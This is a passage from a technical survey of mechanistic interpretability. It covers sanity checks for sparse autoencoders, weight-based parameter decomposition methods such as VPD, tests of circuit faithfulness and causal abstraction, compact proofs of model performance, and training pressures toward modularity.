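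A likely explanation is that language is already full of sparse, readable structure. Even an untrained network responds consistently to a given word, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe but reveal nothing about the network's reasoning. In later layers, however, features in trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, while those in untrained networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores do not prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models.

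In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Each type explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the true features, though the type of autoencoder matters a great deal.

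The researchers also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, while restricting how far the feature directions could move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the restriction was fairly loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows it a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so these features could still learn a lot. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained by one type of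 autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58. However, the fixed directions still matched normal ones at identifying a topic from a single feature. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often fit the topic by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. A bad description of a good feature may also lead to a low readability score, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* proposes measures that do not need a written description.

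### Features with the same label and different effects

Labels can be wrong even for features that affect the network's output. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check a label completely, by running the model on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found they had misread several features. One had seemed, in ordinary text, to represent sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common in less clear-cut areas, such as the many kinds of refusal.

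One improvement is to label features by what they influence as well as by what activates them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote words for green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature mainly drove later features for writing colours as computer codes, and inhibiting it changed the answer when they asked for the code for green.

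They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and 0.5 is the average for guessing, it scored 0.457 using only the passages that activated each feature. Adding the words each feature promoted and the later features it drove improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately difficult, so ordinary labels are probably more informative in most cases. But even with all the available information, Claude often failed to identify which of a few similar features affected the answer.

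## Dividing the weights into mechanisms

Sparse dictionaries describe a network's activations, but the network computes those activations using its weights, so some researchers divide the weights into pieces. This approach is called parameter decomposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if gradient descent encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there. Goodfire, which has done much of this research, gives the example of a "Paris feature", which shows that a model represents Paris but not how the model builds or uses that representation.

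Transcoders show how some features produce others, but someone who finds a worrying feature in a transcoder doesn't learn which of the original weights to change. A mechanism found by dividing the weights is part of the original network, so researchers can remove or edit it directly.

### Four requirements

There are infinitely many ways to write a table of numbers as a sum of other tables, and nearly all of them are useless. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the pieces, which they call parameter components:

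1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few of them as possible.
3. On any input, removing the unneeded components, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. The third requirement defines mechanistic faithfulness, and it is much stricter than a test that only removes all the unneeded components at once. Suppose one component raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 3, so both count as needed.

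The third requirement also rules out components that merely form a lookup table. Someone could make a separate component for each training example, built to give the right output on that example alone, and add one more so that the components sum to the network's weights. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would explain nothing about how the network works. They fail the third requirement because switching on some of the other components would ruin the output.

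### Three mechanisms in two dimensions

The first requirement is more controversial, because mechanisms that share dimensions don't always add up. Suppose a network stores three features in two numbers, using arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The matrix that stores the features has these arrows as its three columns. It splits into three components, each with one of the columns and zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is present, the input is (1, 0, 0) and the first component outputs (1, 0). The other two output zero whether they are on, off or somewhere in between. This division meets all four requirements, even though three mechanisms share two dimensions.

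In *StefanHex's Shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the first paper on this kind of parameter decomposition, gives an example where it does not work so well. A matrix multiplies the two stored numbers by 5, but the three components that seem natural for it add up to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5. Each component has the form 5vvᵀ, which measures how far the stored point lies along one arrow and writes five times that amount in the same direction. When only the first feature is present, the first component alone gives the correct answer, (5, 0).

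Shrinking each component by a third corrects the total, but the first component then outputs only (3.33, 0). The other two supply the missing (1.67, 0), so every input needs all three components. Heimersheim could not find another division that made sense. A commenter on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* generalized the objection, arguing that when features outnumber dimensions on both sides of a matrix, the method can only return the whole transformation.

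That answer seems right for this matrix. The third arrow is the negative of the sum of the first two, so any matrix that multiplies those two by 5 must do the same to the third. Multiplying the third feature by 5 is therefore not a separate mechanism that the network could have learned or left out. The objection is more serious for a whole layer, because its nonlinear function can treat overlapping features differently. Heimersheim notes that transcoders divide a 768-by-3,072 matrix into 24,576 parts, which would add up to a much larger matrix than the original. If networks work that way, no set of components that adds up to the weights can describe them. Parameter decomposition has recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks with superposition, but this doesn't show how often large networks have mechanisms that add up to their weights.

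### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) described the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which trained components to add up to the original weights while using only those that contributed most to each output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took up 100 times as much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called APD impractical because of the amount of computation it needed and its sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

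A later method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), divides each weight matrix into much smaller pieces called rank-one subcomponents. Each has the form uvᵀ, which means it measures how far the layer's input lies along a read direction, v, and adds that amount of a write direction, u, to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and a full component may combine subcomponents from several matrices. SPD also trains a second network to estimate which subcomponents are needed for each input, and checks these estimates by weakening the rest by random amounts.

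Random checks were too lenient for language models. In decompositions trained with them, a deliberate search could find ablations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the reconstruction worse than random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 method, therefore searches for the most damaging ablations during training.

### How the adversarial method works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

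W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss. The second network, called the causal-importance function, reads the original model's activations and gives every subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 for each token. A g of 1 means that the output depends on the subcomponent, and a g of 0 means that it does not. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

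Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with a g of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with a g of 0 can have any strength. The remainder Δ always has a g of 0. Whatever the values of r, the masked model should make nearly the same predictions as the original.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the causal-importance function together to minimize a weighted sum of five losses:

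| Loss | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when r is chosen to do the most damage |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when r is random |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that many tokens need |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty for a g of 0.1 therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.4, which pushes weakly needed subcomponents towards zero. The frequency loss favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, one subcomponent needed for half the tokens is penalized about 7% more than two subcomponents each needed for a quarter. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss after noticing subcomponents that did one job when their activation was positive and another when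 it was negative, like the two poles of the neurons Cammarata studied.

Random masks can miss a serious fault. Suppose 50 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each raise an output by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1. Their effects cancel when all 100 are present, and random masks typically shift the output by only about 0.3. A search can find the mask that keeps the first 50 and removes the rest, which shifts the output by 5.

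That search may be too strict, however. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms produce a little interference that normally cancels out, and a search could exploit this noise even if the decomposition were good. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the same choice of r to every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. This makes it harder to exploit the noise in one text and easier to expose faults that affect many. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

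### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed the 28 million weights outside the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and a typical token needed 205.

The researchers judged how much of the model these pieces captured by comparing the loss of several masked versions with the original model's loss at earlier points in training.

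| Subcomponents kept, without Δ | Loss | Share of the original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents therefore add up to nearly the whole model, but the 205 supposedly needed to process a token perform only as well as the model did after 12% of its training. This is still respectable for a method that replaces every layer at once. The only comparable figure the researchers found was 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

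The adversarial results are weaker. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the predictions moved from the original model's. The divergence was 0.83 after a search of 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Treating all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely would give at most about 11. A long enough search can therefore ruin the model's predictions by changing only subcomponents that VPD classifies as unneeded.

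VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way when both used the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD was no longer clearly better. They replaced all four feed-forward layers at once and gave each replacement either the original model's activations or activations that included the errors of earlier replacements.

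| Method | Increase in loss, clean inputs | Increase in loss, inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but failed badly under the others. They had apparently learned both to imitate the layers and to compensate for particular errors. VPD's consistency across conditions is a stronger reason to favor it than its accuracy.

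VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers made eight times as many subcomponents available, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (by a slightly different count), whereas transcoders used most of their features, however many they had. VPD's subcomponents were no more interpretable than the features of ordinary transcoders. In a test where a language model had to spot the one passage that did not activate a part, the two scored about equally, but only after the researchers ignored values of g below 0.1.

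### Attention spread over several heads

VPD's most distinctive results concern attention, which transcoders leave out. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from the earlier one. Because VPD divides both the query and key matrices into subcomponents, each score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents instead of pairs of features:

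score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · R u_k)(v_k · y)

Here x and y are the activations at the current and earlier positions, q and k are a query and a key subcomponent, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The write directions differ between heads, but a single subcomponent covers all six heads in a layer.

Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as the mechanism for this behavior. In the second layer of this model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on more than 96% of tokens, produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head where it was strong, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect. This is good evidence that the mechanism spans several heads and that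 removing the best-known head would remove only part of it.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to boundaries in the text. Another pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems", though somewhat crudely, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

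### Six subcomponents or 150

The model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, first by removing everything else. Six were enough, and with only these the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. They formed two readable pathways. One carried information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other recognised "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow.

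That increase is suspicious, because subcomponents that explain how the model reached 0.586 should not give a much higher probability. When the researchers used a search to find damaging strengths for the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six could produce the right answer but could not suppress competing ones. The researchers then repeated the selection using such damaging strengths, called adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The researchers did not try to explain all 150.

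The two pathways are probably real. Ablating the last subcomponent of the first pathway in the original model changed the model's top prediction to "his". On the matching sentence about a prince, the adversarial method selected 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 but not those that carried the information that the subject was female. But the pathways are a small part of the mechanism, and someone who saw only the graph of six would have had no reason to suspect the rest. A commenter on *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* had worried that learned masks could pick out mechanisms that the model does not have. The researchers replied that their strict definition of an unneeded component should prevent this. The princess example supports both the worry and the reply, since masks learned without that definition gave a misleading result.

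### Changing the model by hand

If a subcomponent carries out one mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by putting "o" after a colon that starts an emoticon. Colons have many other uses, so the edit had to depend on context. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that responded to the first character of an emoticon, chose one, and replaced its write direction with the direction that promotes "o".

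The edit worked, but not as well as LoRA with enough training data. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to the original weights. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them, so most edits would probably be harder.

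*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the same decomposition to target the model's German. Limiting fine-tuning to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German improved the results. StefanHex was impressed that the model kept its other languages, but asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well, though StefanHex expected VPD to do better. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the success depended on dividing the weights.

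### Whether the mechanisms are really there

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about, but they report several limitations in the paper. The weight on the importance loss is one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. This setting and two learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. The researchers also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and their graphs show how strongly one part influences another but not the function that connects them.

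The causal-importance function is hard to interpret. Going by the dimensions in the paper, it has more than 500 million weights, compared with the 28 million it helps to explain. Researchers can test its outputs by ablation, but they don't know how it computes them. For larger models, Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation that the published full decomposition needed.

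VPD also relies on different inputs needing different parts of the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that VPD would struggle to separate many mechanisms in one layer if every token used all of them. It can find a mechanism that is nearly always active, as the attention to recent tokens shows, but it can't tell two such mechanisms apart unless their use varies somewhat between inputs.

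A more basic doubt is whether a network has one correct set of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for read and write directions separately, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13 and 0.01 on the same measures, so the agreement is far above chance. But single-layer transcoders trained the usual way scored 0.81, and only those trained on the final predictions scored as low as VPD, at 0.44.

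The researchers suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, two runs could divide the same weights differently and both be right. A subcomponent that seems to have a single function would still be useful for editing the model, but a single run would not give a complete list of what the model contains, as is also true of sparse autoencoders.

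## When a decomposition is true to the network

Whether two decompositions of the same network can both be right depends on what we require of an explanation. The usual requirement is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes rather than just matching its outputs. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on tests, and a wrong explanation can pass many of them.

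### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John". The researchers attributed this to a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names, discounts the repeated one and copies the other. They judged the circuit by three criteria:

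- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every part that the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers disable the same parts in the circuit and in the model, and check that the two still perform alike.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no parts that are irrelevant to the task.

The first criterion is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense because it compares only performance. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's activations with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The whole model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one on average, and the circuit fell short by 0.46, or 13%. The circuit also failed the most difficult tests. One complication was a set of backup heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are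 disabled.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of how a circuit can match every output and still be wrong. The 2025 paper describes a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out the true mechanism, which uses both, and could not decide between the other two. Interventions on single neurons do better:

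| With X = 1 | No change | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with only B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who believed in the first circuit would expect to destroy the network's ability by disabling A, and would be mistaken.

Minimality is also ambiguous for parts that cancel each other out, like the earlier pair of components, one of which raised an output by 3 while the other lowered it by 3. A search that removes one part at a time keeps both, although removing them together would change nothing. Whether they belong in the explanation is partly a matter of choice.

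Large circuits are harder to judge. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three criteria to the way a language model learns from examples in its prompt. A 79-head circuit kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer, while a 189-head circuit did better than the intact model. The larger circuit probably leaves out heads that work against the right answer, which Wang and colleagues also found in GPT-2 small. If so, it performs the task well but doesn't fully explain how the model performs it.

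### How the test affects the score

To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the signals it normally receives from the rest of the network, so its parts work under unusual conditions. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much this matters by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness in a standard way, based on how close its predicted probabilities were to the model's, and then counted how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the better score matched fewer answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

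The result depends heavily on what replaces the missing signals. In a task that involved completing a range of years with a later year, the score favoured the worse of two edited versions of a published circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from another prompt, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. The count of matching answers always used replacements from other prompts, so it is also an imperfect, indirect test of the mechanism. Still, the jump to 53.4% shows that different replacements can favour different circuits, which is reason to distrust a score based on only one kind of replacement.

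Another choice is whether to keep all the outgoing connections of the selected parts or only those the search selected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping all of them could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Swapping values between inputs

A circuit that passes these tests contains the right parts, but we may still not know what each part computes. Causal abstraction is a way to test claims about that. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named variables, and a map, τ, that translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm:

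τ(network after change i) = algorithm after the change corresponding to i

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, then answers "yes" if both checks give the same result. In the network, one pair of neurons computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so the map translates "these neurons have the same activation" into "the first check succeeded". A second pair of neurons does the same for x₃ and x₄.

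To test the map, we can run the network on one input and replace the first pair's activations with those from another input:

| Run | First two equal? | Last two equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | No | Yes | No |
| First input, with the first pair's activations from the second | No | No | Yes |

Both original inputs give the answer "no", but after the swap the algorithm predicts "yes", and the network also outputs "yes". There would be no reason to expect this from a network that had only memorised the answers to the 16 possible inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The experiment that replaced Texas features with California ones and made Claude answer "Sacramento" followed similar logic. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes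 circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods within the same theory.

### Many explanations for one network

Researchers usually stop after finding one explanation that passes their tests, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation that does. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the first input or only the second is 1.

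The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then looked for consistent ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. The numbers get so large because the same neuron can be interpreted as different gates, depending on which activations we count as "true". For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only activations above 1.5.

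Swapping values did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

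The tests behind these alarming counts were not very demanding. The 85 circuits only had to give the right outputs after the rest of the network was deleted, so some could fail a test of completeness, as the circuit with only A does. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so richer behaviour plausibly narrows the choice. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

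Bayat Makou and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, which differed between common and rare tokens and even between repeated searches on the same kind of token. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most kinds recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Each search had apparently sampled from the many redundant connections of one mechanism.

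*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports exceptions to that conclusion, in which the circuits differed and were not interchangeable. Researchers who find two circuits for one behaviour therefore need to test each on the other's inputs before deciding whether they have found two mechanisms.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The neurons in the example with two equality checks were easy to translate, but a variable may be spread over a whole layer. Researchers therefore train a map that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between inputs, and convert the result back. The search for separable subspaces described earlier used similar linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without some such limit, the definition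 rules out almost nothing.

Their proof applies to any network and algorithm that solve the same task, under a few further assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

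The second assumption lets a complicated enough map work as a lookup table that identifies the input and assigns the algorithm's variables their correct values. After a swap, the map only has to convert the variables back into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map then performs the computation that researchers would attribute to the network.

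Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they trained nonlinear maps on language models for the task with Mary and John. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map trained on it was nearly perfect from the start. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map. In a smaller network, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear map was not powerful enough.

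### Linear maps, new inputs and several right answers

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as it should in a good test. Sutter and colleagues recommend this limit when there is reason to think the features are linear, but they have no general justification for it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have supplied part of the solution. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that only rotate the activations avoided this problem but failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

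Researchers can also require a map to work on new inputs. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names absent from the maps' training data. A map that had captured how the model tracks names in general should have worked on those too. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that researchers should study these questions in connection with generalization and prediction. Testing on new inputs seems the best available remedy because it applies to any kind of map, but it works only if the new inputs change something that the map could have memorised.

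Or researchers could accept that a network has several valid descriptions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. This standard is reasonable when the descriptions predict the same effects for every intervention that matters. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B predict different effects, and someone who wanted to remove a dangerous ability would have to know about both neurons.

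### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

A method for explaining systems is easiest to judge on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record or disable any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

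The researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another does not, so it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

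The study gives particular reason for caution about ablation, because even a perfect double dissociation between two games would not have revealed an adder. Full access was not enough either, and researchers who study neural networks also have full access, since they can read every weight.

Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study doesn't show that neural networks are beyond understanding. They could only start the games, not play them, and they acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also thought that a deliberate search for an adder might succeed. Interpretability researchers can choose such narrow tasks and use causal abstraction to test for a specific algorithm. Their equivalent of the microprocessor is InterpBench, a set of small networks with known mechanisms. When Geng and colleagues used ten of these networks, the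 faithfulness score sometimes ranked an altered circuit above the known mechanism, even though the altered circuit matched fewer of the network's answers.

### From an explanation to a proof

These tests all use only a sample of inputs and interventions. A proof could cover every input, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to make such proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each model's attention to a number grew by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and the model copied whatever it attended to.

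The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A second proof uses the model's structure to show that checking simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers each, is enough. The shortest proofs also use the explanation, for example by treating attention as a function of a number's size alone. Anything the explanation omits could lower the model's accuracy, so these proofs have to allow for the largest drop it could cause.

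| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| One of the best short proofs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation again, but its guarantee drops by 25 points because the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The guarantee is therefore also a measure of faithfulness, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it as a test for explanations found by any method.

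The main obstacle is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a model's matrices separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The model had only one layer and no feed-forward neurons, so the problem is likely to be much worse in a large language model. A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which is very hard to write for honesty, though it is easy for this model's task of finding the largest of four numbers.

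Later work has extended the approach, though only to small problems. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have proved useful bounds for networks trained on modular addition and related operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. The paper describes an attempt to build proofs from the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but does not yet include a complete proof.

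Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, takes this approach. Its method calculates a network's average loss from the network's structure, without running it on any examples, and is substantially more efficient than averaging over random inputs. So far the method has been demonstrated only on wide networks with random weights, which are untrained and so have no learned mechanism to explain.

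## Training pressures that make networks modular

Ordinary training rewards only a network's outputs, so people who want separable parts may have to add a pressure that favours such parts. Biologists have long looked for similar pressures in nature, where organs and brain regions are far more distinct than the parts of most networks produced by simulated evolution. Two of their explanations are that modules help organisms adapt when goals change, and that connections use up resources.

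### Changing goals and costly connections

Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small neural networks to recognize objects on an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the networks had to detect whether both sides contained one. In each generation, the better networks produced slightly mutated copies of themselves. Under this fixed goal, evolution produced tangled networks. When the goal kept switching between detecting objects on both sides and detecting an object on at least one side, the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers.

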